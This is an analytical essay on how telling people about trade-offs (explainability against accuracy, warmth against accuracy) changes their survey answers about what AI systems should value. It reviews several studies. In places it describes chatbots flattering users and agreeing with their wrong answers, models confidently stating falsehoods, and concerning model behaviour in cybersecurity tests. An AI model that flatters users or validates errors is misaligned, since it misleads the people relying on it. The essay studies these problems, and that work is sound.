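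A large loss of accuracy in a system that screens loan applications is only an assumption until someone tests that system. There is some evidence that systems that read free text lose accuracy with present methods. Neither result measures the loss for chatbots, which write answers rather than sort cases.

### Problems that no trade-off can yet solve

Truthfulness was the most common request in PRISM, yet leading models still confidently state falsehoods, and newer models are not always better. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the revised test in October. The lowest rate on the leaderboard is 4%. Participants can reasonably ask for fewer confident errors, but nobody can promise to eliminate them.

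Developers also cannot guarantee that a model will follow its specification, as OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Ordinary testing can miss smaller failures too. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained looked normal on general tests, so a developer who added "be warm" to a specification and ran only those tests might not notice the extra errors.

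On contested subjects, even defining success is difficult. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in *Measuring political bias in Claude* that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Its test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political positions and compares the quality of the two answers. OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, looks for five faults in individual answers, including dismissing the user's view, stating a political opinion as the model's own and covering one side more fully. A model that was equally dismissive of left and right could look even-handed in a paired comparison but still do badly on OpenAI's test.

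Neither test shows whether an answer is true. Treating two positions equally is reasonable when they differ over values, but it can mislead when one of them is factually wrong, as with the PRISM user who took accurate replies about COVID vaccines for propaganda. Accuracy tests avoid this problem by using questions with settled answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Participants therefore cannot infer from the seven-point figure how much warmth would distort an answer about abortion or immigration, where people disagree about what an undistorted answer would be.

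## Why an answer may change when a cost is attached

If the answers to a survey change when it discloses one of these costs, people may have the same preferences as before but be answering a different question. They may also have learned something they did not know, or formed a preference where they had none. Or the wording may have pushed them towards an answer. A developer would want to act on the new answer in some of these cases and distrust it in others.

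### The question changed and the preference did not

A woman might be willing to give up at most 5 percentage points of accuracy for an explanation. When a survey asks how important explainability is, she ticks "very important". A researcher then offers her two systems for screening loan applications. One is 95% accurate and gives no reasons, and the other is 92% accurate and explains its decisions. She chooses the one that explains, because she loses only 3 points of accuracy. If the explaining system were only 85% accurate, she would turn it down, because she would lose 10 points. She would still call explainability "very important", and all of her answers would be consistent.

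Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several merits, often describe such a person with an additive value model. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, give it in this form:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + …

Here v(a) is the overall value of option a. Each v₁(a), v₂(a) and so on is the option's score on one quality, from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. Each w is the weight of that quality, and the weights add up to 1. In the woman's choice, the explaining system scores 1 on explainability and 0 on accuracy, and the other system scores the reverse. Her weights have to reflect what is at stake, which is 5 points' worth of explanation against however many points of accuracy she would lose.

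| Accuracy given up | Weight of explainability | Weight of accuracy | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5/8 = 0.63 | 3/8 = 0.38 | Accepts the explaining system |
| 5 points | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 | Has no preference |
| 10 points | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 | Refuses it |

The weight of explainability nearly halves between the top row and the bottom one, although she values an explanation as much as before. For this reason, decision analysts hold that a weight means nothing without the range over which the quality varies. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call it "an inadequately defined question" to ask how much someone prefers one quality to another without giving the ranges. Morton and Fasolo say they refuse to answer such questions. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public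 decisions*, gives the example that most people will say confidently that life is more important than money, but feel tricked if then asked whether they would spend $100,000 to extend a random patient's life by an hour.

People will rate how important something is without knowing how much it varies between the options, and they tend to ignore that range even when they know it. Baron describes an experiment by Gregory Fischer in which people weighed holiday against salary in choosing a job. The salary varied by $10,000, while the holiday varied from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another, so the weight of holiday relative to salary should have roughly doubled. When people assigned weights directly, it did not rise. It came closer to doubling when they had to compare the two improvements, for example by judging that the extra holiday was worth a fifth of the extra pay. An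 importance rating for explainability could therefore easily be the same whether the cost is 3 points or 10.

Importance ratings may still measure something. Morton and Fasolo mention a colleague's claim that people can judge a quality on a general scale, from "neutral" to "good", whatever the options at hand, though they knew of no direct test. If he is right, the woman's answer of "very important" is true of her, but a developer cannot use it to decide which of the two systems to build.

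The additive model also assumes that an explanation is worth the same however accurate the system is, which is doubtful here. Explanations are partly meant to help applicants spot mistakes, so they may be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. The woman might then give up 5 points from a system that is 95% accurate and 7 from one that is 80% accurate, again without changing her mind about anything.

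### The person learned a fact

Another respondent may want explanations as a means to accuracy, because he assumes that a system that can explain itself will make fewer mistakes. If he learns that the explaining system makes more mistakes, he loses his reason for wanting it, so he should stop choosing it and rate explainability as less important. His rating may not fall all the way, since Baron reports that people have trouble separating means from ends and keep valuing the means even when it makes no difference to the end.

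Some evidence suggests that correcting a belief can change a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that students' preferences changed once they learned the facts. If answers to a survey on AI change because people learn about a cost, the people who change their answers should be those who did not already know about it, and the change should last as long as they remember and believe what they learned.

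If people learn from the cost they are shown, it also matters whether that cost is real. A researcher can find the woman's 5-point limit with an assumed figure. But if the man revises his view of explainability because of a figure the researcher made up, the researcher has misled him. A member of one of the ICO's juries who took its hypothetical accuracy figures for estimates of real systems would have left with a false belief.

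Learning about an unsolved problem has a slightly different effect. The respondent who wanted an assistant that never agrees with a false belief may settle for "rarely" once she hears that "never" is not yet possible, but she would still take the guarantee if it became available. If the researcher records only her second answer, the developer loses a reason to work on the problem.

### The preference formed during the survey

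Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes two decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering a question, rather than before anyone asks. The main evidence is that people rank the same options differently when asked in ways that ought to be equivalent. If so, survey designers should think of themselves as architects who help to build an answer, not as archaeologists who uncover one, as Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison by calling for a "building code", a set of standards for constructing preferences well.

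People's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options one at a time or side by side, which psychologists call separate and joint evaluation. Gregory and colleagues describe studies that compared improvements in consumer goods, such as a better camera, with improvements in air quality. When people said how much they would pay for each improvement by itself, they tended to offer more for the consumer goods, but when they chose between the two, they tended to favour clean air.

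People judge warmth on its own when they rate its importance (separate evaluation), but they compare two options when they choose between a warm assistant and a more accurate one (joint evaluation). A respondent's answer could therefore change even if they already knew everything in the disclosure. The joint answer is not obviously the better guide. A developer setting a default has to compare the two assistants, but most of its users will only ever talk to the one it picks.

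Numbers can have little effect on answers that people construct on the spot. In a 1979 experiment that Gregory and colleagues recount, people said how many times more or less serious deaths from various causes were than a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for some people and $10,000 for others, but both groups gave almost the same multiples. They rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the larger sum and 0.89 times the smaller one, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. The respondents seem to have had a clear sense of which deaths were worse without having a dollar value in mind for any of them.

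Morton and Fasolo discuss a possible reason, taken from the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. When people judge by feeling, quantity hardly matters, because nobody feels a hundred times worse about 200,000 dead birds than about 2,000. To take account of scale, people also have to calculate. A survey respondent may likewise feel much the same about two wrong answers in a hundred as about ten.

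If preferences form through reflection, a researcher might get better answers by helping people reflect. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried this with 30 participants in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, building on Baruch Fischhoff's argument that reflection turns vague values into concrete preferences. In the larger of their two studies, people watched a simulated agent pick apples near other agents' orchards and judged whether it was respectful. A chatbot guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked why each did or didn't matter. A language model given these dialogues predicted people's later judgments 9–12% more accurately than one given their feedback without the reflection. This is modest support for the idea. The participants came from one university, and they labelled the test scenarios only after the dialogue, so the study does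 not show how they would have labelled them without it. The dialogues may also have improved the predictions just by giving the model more text.

Baron thinks it is too early to conclude that there is nothing to measure. In his view, people have ultimate standards but lack the information to apply them. Someone may care about wild animals and still have no idea what preventing an oil spill is worth, because she does not know what oil does to sea otters. She makes up her answer on the spot, but she bases it on her concern for animals. The same could be true of people who hate being misled but have never thought about chatbots' error rates.

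### The disclosure pushed

The wording of a true statement can still influence people's answers. In the earlier choice between a warm assistant with 20 wrong answers in 100 and a plain one with 13, a researcher can report that warmth increases wrong answers by more than half, or that it reduces right answers by about 8%. Both are correct, but the first sounds far worse. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are identical. They also note that question order has an effect, and conclude that any attempt to elicit people's views also influences them.

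People's answers may also depend on the starting point. Morton and Fasolo recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more company. Among those who imagined that their present job was lonely but close to home, 70% chose the shorter commute, compared with 33% of those who imagined a sociable job with a long commute. People seem to mind losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining something similar. So survey respondents asked whether to make a warm assistant more accurate may answer differently from those asked whether to make an accurate assistant warmer.

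People tend to give a quality more total weight when it is split into parts, as Morton and Fasolo also report. A briefing that lists wrong diagnoses, wrong doses and wrong dates separately would probably make accuracy seem more important than one that mentions "errors" once. Participants may also defer to the researcher. If a survey draws attention to a drawback, they can reasonably guess that they are supposed to care about it.

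Framing has the most effect on people who have no settled view, so this explanation overlaps with the idea that preferences form during the survey. The practical difference is that framing shifts answers in a particular direction. If it explains the change, an equally accurate disclosure worded to favor the opposite answer should shift answers back.

### Refusing the exchange

Some people refuse to trade certain values, whatever they are offered in return. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values. Weighing such a value against money is a taboo trade-off, while choosing between two sacred values, such as one life and another, is a tragic trade-off.

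In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1,000,000 either on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.41 when he spent the money on other needs and 2.45 when he saved the boy. But even when he saved the boy, he provoked more outrage if he had thought about it at length than if he had decided at once. In another version, where he had one liver and two dying boys, the slow decision provoked less outrage than the quick one, 3.18 against 4.37. People apparently wanted him to agonise over a tragic choice between two lives but to dismiss a taboo trade of a life for money. Someone who feels this way about a value would see even careful consideration of a trade-off question as a small betrayal of it.

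None of this research concerned AI. In questions about AI, the most likely sacred values are racial equality, which Tetlock and colleagues give as an example, and perhaps a defendant's right to know why a court is sending him to prison. People will differ over which values are sacred. In another of the experiments, buying and selling votes, organs or the right to a jury trial outraged liberal, conservative and socialist students, but hardly bothered libertarians.

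Analysts can easily misread a refusal to make a trade-off. Suppose a man believes that no court should rely on a score it cannot explain. If he has to choose between two systems, he picks the one that explains its scores, whether it is 3 points less accurate or 30. The analyst concludes that he values an explanation as much as a very large gain in accuracy, when he meant that no gain could make up for the lack of one. If the survey asks him to name a price instead, he may decline or write zero, which looks like indifference. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey on air quality in which 35% of respondents either refused to name a sum or put zero, though their answers on other scales showed that they valued the improvement highly. An option such as "I would not accept either of these" would at least let analysts count such people separately.

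People who refuse to trade away a value sometimes change their answer. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, found that asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on values they had said they would never trade. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Trade-offs involving AI are easy to reframe in this way. "Ten points of accuracy" sounds like a technical quantity, and setting it against a patient's right to an explanation may seem crass. "Ten more patients in every hundred with the wrong diagnosis" presents both options as affecting people's health. The second wording may be more honest because it describes what the errors do, but an organiser who wanted fewer refusals would also choose it.

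### How a study could tell these apart

| What happened | Importance rating | Choice | After a few weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question changed | Stays the same | Depends on the size of the cost | Same answer to the same question |
| The person learned a fact | Falls if the value was only a means | Changes among people who did not know | Lasts while the person remembers and believes it |
| The preference formed during the survey | Varies with the format | Varies with the format | May drift |
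| The disclosure pushed | Follows the wording | Reverses when the wording does | Probably fades |
| The person refused the exchange | Stays at the top | Ignores the size of the cost | Holds, unless someone recasts the exchange |

If people are randomly assigned to read about the cost or not, a difference between the groups must come from the disclosure or from luck, and a large sample makes luck unlikely. But this shows only that the disclosure had an effect, which any row of the table except the last could explain. To narrow down the explanation, the study needs more groups. Some people could read that explanations cost 3 points and others that they cost 10. If both groups choose alike, they are probably reacting to the mention of a cost or refusing to trade, rather than weighing the size of the cost. Reversing the wording for half of each group would show whether the wording pushes people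 toward one answer.

Learning is harder to isolate, because a trade-off question has to state the cost, which both changes the question and informs people. A researcher could separate the two effects by presenting the same figure to one group as an assumption ("suppose explanations reduced accuracy by 10 points") and to another as a finding ("tests found that explanations reduced accuracy by 10 points"). Both groups would consider the same trade-off, but only the second would learn something about the world. The second wording is legitimate only if somebody has measured the 10-point reduction. A knowledge check beforehand would show who already knew about the cost, but asking whether explanations reduce accuracy suggests that they do, so the check is safer among several unrelated questions.

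If people's ratings stay the same while their choices change, this is weaker evidence of a changed question than it seems, because ratings can also stay the same when preferences change. Fischer's participants, for example, did not adjust their weights when they should have. It would be more convincing if the people who at first heard nothing about costs later faced the same choices and showed the same limit of about 5 points. Re-testing people later has a similar weakness, since they may remember and repeat an answer they made up in the first session.

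### Which answer should count

If only the question changed, and not the person's preferences, there is no dispute about which answer to use. The woman in the example was truthful both times, and a developer choosing between two systems needs the answer that involves a choice. The dispute is about people whose preferences changed or who had none to begin with.

The case for using people's first answer, given before they learn the costs, is that it reflects the public's own view. Most people who use an AI system will never read a briefing about it, so 500 people who have read one are no longer typical. Whoever writes the briefing also gains power over the result. But a first answer may depend on a mistake, and it seems odd to honour a wish for explanations that the person would drop on hearing how the system works. Kanwal and Tran support correcting factual errors that influence preferences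 when the evidence is reliable, but they exclude moral disagreement. This limit is sensible but hard to keep to in practice. For example, "explanations reduce accuracy" is a factual claim, but Rudin and the DARPA programme disagreed about whether it is true of a given system.

One proposal for settling the dispute is reflective endorsement, which asks whether people still approve of what happened when they look back on it. Kanwal and Tran state it as a limit on how an AI system may treat its users:

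D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D is how much they would then wish it had gone differently, and ε is the amount of regret the rule tolerates. Under this rule, an informed survey answer would count if participants still stood by it some time after the briefing. This is attractive because it lets participants judge their own answers, but someone has to choose when to ask them again. Participants might endorse an answer after a week, when the briefing is fresh, and regret it after a year of using the assistant they asked for.

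A more serious objection is that a process that changes people enough will also make them approve of the change. A company could brief participants until they wanted what it already planned to sell, and they might thank it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit influence, both in total and at each step. They measure it by comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline treatment. An experiment that randomly leaves some people unbriefed provides such a baseline. But a cap on the size of the change is a crude safeguard for a survey, because a briefing that corrects a serious misconception ought to change answers a lot.

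A stricter rule would accept a change only if people approve of it by the standards they held both before and after it. Kanwal and Tran discuss one such rule, from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. They object that doing nothing always passes and that the rule would often recommend it. In a consultation, the rule would tend to favour the uninformed answer whenever it conflicted with the informed one.

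Testing the endorsement itself may be more useful. Approval from people who have heard only one account of the costs is worth little, since they have had no chance to reject that account. An informed answer deserves more weight if people keep it after a second briefing by someone who disputes the first. For explainability, plenty of researchers on both sides could write one.

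## Experiments that compare answers with and without the cost

Very few researchers studying AI values have told a random half of their participants what a value costs and then asked everyone the same question. Some have asked about a value with and without its cost, but they put the two questions to different people or changed other wording too. Others randomly varied what people learned about an AI system, but measured something other than the values people prefer.

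### Explainability by itself, then against accuracy

The most complete evidence is about explainability. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In the first five, participants were asked how important explainability is. In the last two, they could get it only by giving up accuracy.

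| Study | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170 American crowdworkers | Rate explainability for 20 uses of AI | Median 4 out of 5 |
| 1B | 258 Americans, representative sample | Same, with "understandable" for "explainable" | Mean 3.70 |
| 1C | 246 Britons, representative sample | Same as 1B | Mean 3.68 |
| 2 | 84 American crowdworkers | Rate explainability for 5 uses, varying stakes and scarcity | Higher with high stakes and scarce resources |
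| 3A | 261 Americans, representative sample | Rate explainability at four levels of accuracy | Mean 3.72 or more at every level |
| 3B | 112 American crowdworkers | Set a slider between accuracy and explainability | Mean −0.36, on the accuracy side |
| 3C | 1,344 Americans, representative sample | Same slider | Mean −0.32, on the accuracy side |

In the first study, participants read a definition of explainability and 20 short descriptions of real uses. For each use, they rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a person.

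Participants cared more about explainability when a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce. In the first three studies, nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so Study 2 varied the two separately. It covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and seats for standby passengers, each in four versions. High stakes raised the rated importance of explainability by about 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by about 0.49.

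Before Study 3A, participants were told to assume that the AI was accurate. Study 3A instead gave each person four sliders per use, for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate systems but stayed above "moderately important" at all four levels. Participants were still only rating importance and did not yet have to give up any accuracy.

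Studies 3B and 3C asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". The researchers scored the midpoint as 0 and the accuracy side as negative, so the two negative averages in the table lean towards accuracy. The paper's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, which puts both averages only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. Many participants may therefore have preferred the explainable AI.

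Participants preferred accuracy more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce. So they were most willing to give up explainability in the situations where Study 2's participants had rated it most important.

### Why this is not a measured change of mind

Nussberger and colleagues call attitudes to explainability "capricious" because people valued it and then sacrificed it. But high stakes can make both explainability and accuracy more important to people. For example, someone might rate explainability 3 and accuracy 3.2 for a trivial decision, and 4 and 4.7 for a grave one. She cares more about explanations when the decision is grave, but she is also more willing to give them up because the gap between her ratings is wider. None of the seven studies asked people to rate accuracy by itself, so we can't tell from the data whether participants were like her. The change in their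 answers fits a change in the question at least as well as it fits a change in their preferences.

Nobody in the studies answered both kinds of question. The importance ratings in 3A and the slider settings in 3C came from different people. Nussberger and colleagues recruited both groups on the same platform within three months and matched both to the American census, so the groups probably did not differ much to begin with. But without two answers from the same person, or random assignment to one of the questions, it is impossible to count how many people would have answered differently once accuracy was at risk.

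The ends of the slider are a bigger problem. A system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it, so a preference for avoiding it is little evidence of how someone would choose between 95% and 85% accuracy. The positions in between had no percentages attached either, so the woman in the earlier example, who would give up 5 percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, would not know where to put the slider. Its setting therefore cannot show how much accuracy someone would give up for an explanation, whereas the ICO's juries at least chose between stated percentages.

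The instructions may also have biased the answers. They defined a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer "mistakes", and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy. The definition of explainability included no comparable harm, such as the difficulty of appealing a rejection without knowing the reason for it. Participants also read that more accurate systems are often less explainable in practice, a claim Rudin would presumably dispute.

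The effects of stakes and scarcity on the slider depend on how the study presents them. In Study 3B each person saw all four versions of a use, which drew attention to the differences. In Study 3C each person saw only one combination, and the effects shrank to 0.06 standard deviations for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. The researchers call these effects extremely small, and the interval for scarcity includes zero. They then ran a version that did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, and the effect of scarcity was no longer significant. People seem to have taken stakes into account mainly when the questionnaire pointed them out.

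The overall preference for accuracy is better supported. The published test treats every slider setting as independent, although each person in 3B supplied 20 of them, which makes the average look more precise than it is. But even if each person had given the same answer every time, both averages would still be clearly below zero. Americans imagining such systems probably consider explainability important but, on average, would choose accuracy if they could have only one.

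Nussberger and colleagues add that all their participants came from the US and the UK and judged systems before knowing how the decisions turned out. A patient who received a wrong diagnosis and no explanation for it may judge the system differently.

### A poll that brought in competition

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports an American poll that asked about some of the same principles with and without costs. Fathom is an AI governance nonprofit that takes no donations from companies. Its pollsters questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then saw principles with a cost attached, such as holding companies accountable "even if this creates liability risks", and finally chose between competing positions.

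Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could match people across most intellectual work. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Only 47% supported international coordination to manage such a slowdown, and support fell to 34% when the question said that the US would have to give up some control.

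Most of the drop in support from 83% to 34% came before the question mentioned any loss of control. Support fell to 47% when the question changed from slowing AGI to coordinating with other countries. Those are different policies, and someone can want American companies to slow down but have no faith in a treaty. The later fall from 47% to 34% resembles the effect of disclosing a downside, but the wording may also have influenced people's answers, because "giving up control" is a loaded way to describe an agreement that would bind the other countries too.

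The format of the question also affected the result. When respondents had to choose between international coordination and full American control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose American control. Someone could therefore cite the same poll to claim that either about a third or about half of Americans would accept shared control. A support question lets people reject coordination without saying what they would prefer, while a forced choice states the alternative and doesn't let them oppose both.

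In other cases, the cost hardly changed people's answers. With costs attached, 87% still rated accountability as important, and 86% rated trust and verification as important even if it slowed innovation. Fathom concludes that support "barely moved" and treats this as the real test of the public's priorities. I would give this less weight, because respondents were only rating importance and didn't have to give anything up. The costs were also vague, and one fell on companies. Fathom's figures combine everyone who called these items important to any degree, so people could have moved from "very" to "somewhat" without changing the total. On child safety, which 90% had rated very important, respondents split when they had to choose between checking products before launch and releasing them sooner with monitoring afterwards.

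Fathom did not randomly assign people to see a cost. Everyone first gave ratings with no cost mentioned, and respondents who had just called accountability important may have wanted to stay consistent when the cost appeared a few minutes later. That would make support look steadier than it would have been among people who saw the cost from the start.

### Fairness measures and who benefits

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, used random assignment, though they varied guidance about a choice. In March 2024 they brought 109 science and engineering students into a laboratory at the University of Zurich. The students imagined an American employment agency that uses an algorithm to decide which unemployed people get job coaching. A place costs $10,000, and the agency wants to give places to people who will find a job afterwards.

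The algorithm treated white job seekers better than Black ones, but the size of the gap depended on how one measured it. The researchers asked each student which of four comparisons between the two groups was most appropriate.

| What to compare | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Chose it without guidance (of 54) | Chose it with guidance (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are correct | 77% | 72% | 19 | 6 |
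| Share who get a place | 88% | 67% | 14 | 8 |
| Share who get a place, among those who would find a job with coaching | 78% | 69% | 17 | 31 |
| Share who get a place and find a job | 69% | 46% | 4 | 10 |

Students in the comparison group chose straight from the list. The others received a framework that made them think first about utility, meaning how much good each outcome does the person concerned. They began by deciding who benefits:

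1. everyone who gets a place
2. only those who get a place and then find a job
3. everyone about whom the algorithm was right

The students then decided whether all job seekers deserve the same average benefit or the comparison should cover only those who would find a job with coaching. The reason the researchers suggested for the narrower comparison was that money spent on the rest is wasted. The two answers together determined which of the four measures a student had chosen.

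After the guidance, support for comparing correct predictions fell from 35% to 11%, and support for the third measure rose from 31% to 56%. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the fourth measure because it fits their framework best, and they report a clearly significant rise in support for it. But that rise was from 4 of 54 students to 10 of 55, which gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 and well below the 3.28 in the paper. The overall shift across the four measures is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in support for the fourth may be.

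It is doubtful that the shift reflects better-informed preferences. The framework offered three answers to the first question and two to the second, and three of the six combinations led to the third measure. A student who answered at random would therefore have ended up there half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the comparison group. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that the guided students' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random answers. Evenly divided convictions would produce the same pattern, but the structure of the questions could explain most of the rise in the third measure even if no one had thought harder about fairness.

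The framework also gave students no new information about the consequences. Both groups knew what a place cost and what happened to people who missed out, and both had answered test questions about the algorithm's errors. The experiment is therefore closer to changing how people reach an answer than to disclosing trade-offs. It is still relevant to anyone writing a briefing, because a sequence of reasonable-looking questions can favour one conclusion without stating anything false. Kandul and colleagues consider their own guidance beneficial but warn that others could use such methods to manipulate people.

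The guidance also didn't affect how fair the students thought the agency's decisions were. After choosing a measure, all the students calculated the gap by that measure and rated the decisions again, and the two groups gave similar ratings. Students who found a larger gap rated the decisions as less fair, by about 0.6 points for every 10 percentage points. Because students chose their own measures, some of that difference may come from differences between the students who chose each one. Students in Zurich judging racial fairness in another country are also in a very different position from the job seekers the algorithm would sort.

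### Chatbots whose drawbacks stay hidden

In most experiments on chatbots, researchers vary how the assistant behaves but don't tell participants about the drawbacks. The results show what people approve of when those drawbacks are not disclosed.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, each with different instructions. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two flattered the user to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. They then tested how often each version held on to a correct answer when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

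Each participant used only one version. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default one. Naveed and Fain contrast this with PRISM's finding that people most often ask for truthfulness.

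The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Participants did not see the accuracy scores, so they had no reason to accept a cooler manner in exchange for fewer errors. The question of whether a four-day week should be standard also has no correct answer for an accurate assistant to defend. In the writing study, where better feedback might have helped, the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. If the researchers had told a random half of the participants each version's accuracy score, the study would have tested whether knowing about the difference in accuracy changes what people approve of.

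People do not necessarily prefer a more flattering assistant. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the default assistant and the flattering ones, but each study had about 50 people per version, so they could easily have missed a small difference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants rated conversations with a more flattering model slightly lower than those with an ordinary one. The paper suggests that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of flattery that users like. If so, when a survey asks people to compare a "normal" assistant with a "flattering" one, the normal one already flatters users a fair amount.

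### Warning people about the chatbot they are using

Two experiments randomly varied what people learned about a chatbot. In the first, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Only the banner above the conversation differed. Some people saw no banner. Others read that the chatbot was an AI, or that it was an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A final group read this warning plus a sentence saying that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

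Learning that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust it a little less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The shorter warning reduced people's willingness to return by 0.15 standard deviations. This means that about 54% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner would be more willing to return than one who saw the shorter warning. The longer warning was no more effective on this measure. People still felt just as understood and cared for.

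The warnings had no reliable effect on what people took from the conversation. People who saw them were about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who didn't. The title's "not its influence" is slightly too strong. Any benefit was small, but the results leave room for a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting.

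This is the closest research on chatbots has come to testing a disclosed drawback, and it suggests that people do adjust when they learn of one, but not by much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked whether people would use that chatbot again, which does not measure a value preference, because someone might say yes while wishing it were more candid. The warning also left out how often the chatbot would wrongly agree and what a less agreeable one would be like. The researchers suspect that people believed the warning in general but did not think it applied to them. If so, survey respondents who read about an average error rate may react the same way.

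A warning had more effect in the second experiment. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) talked to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's position. Their attitudes moved towards that position by about 13 points on average when they received no disclosure or learned only that they were talking to an AI. When they learned that the chatbot was there to persuade them, the shift was 6.3 points, and they also argued back more, saw the conversation as more manipulative and rated the chatbot as colder.

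The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why one warning had more effect than the other. In the persuasion experiment, people were told the purpose of a chatbot that argued about public questions. The other experiment warned them about a habit the chatbot might have, and that chatbot took the user's side in a private quarrel. The persuasion result raises a problem for consultations, because people push back when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. Participants could see a briefing about the costs of warmth as such an attempt, even if every figure in it is correct.

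There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers tell a random group of participants how much accuracy an assistant loses when it is made warmer, then ask what kind of assistant people want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher have already measured the figures such an experiment would need. There also seems to be no equivalent experiment on refusals. A researcher could tell some participants that an assistant which refuses fewer harmless requests may also help with a few more dangerous ones, then ask all participants how cautious an assistant should be.

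### Two trials without results

Two teams registered experiments in 2026 that come closer, but neither has published results.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, describe a planned study of 800 American adults. Each participant answers multiple-choice questions, sees an AI's answer to 30 of them and rates that answer from 0 to 5 stars. The AI may agree or disagree with the participant, and may be right or wrong in either case. Half learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and half learn it afterwards. The team also varies how often the AI agrees with a participant's wrong answer, while keeping the AI's accuracy nearly constant.

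This design is useful because of when it reveals the correct answer. Raters who help train a model may reward errors they have not noticed, and the ratings people give after seeing the correct answer show whether they would still reward those errors. Both groups rate the same kind of answer on the same scale and differ only in what they know, so a gap between their ratings would be good evidence that people had learned a fact. Caprini and colleagues also give participants a reason to answer sincerely by linking the ratings to the kind of AI answers that people would like to receive. However, participants learn only whether one particular answer is correct, not that a trait such as agreeableness makes errors more common, which is the sort of cost a developer would have to disclose.

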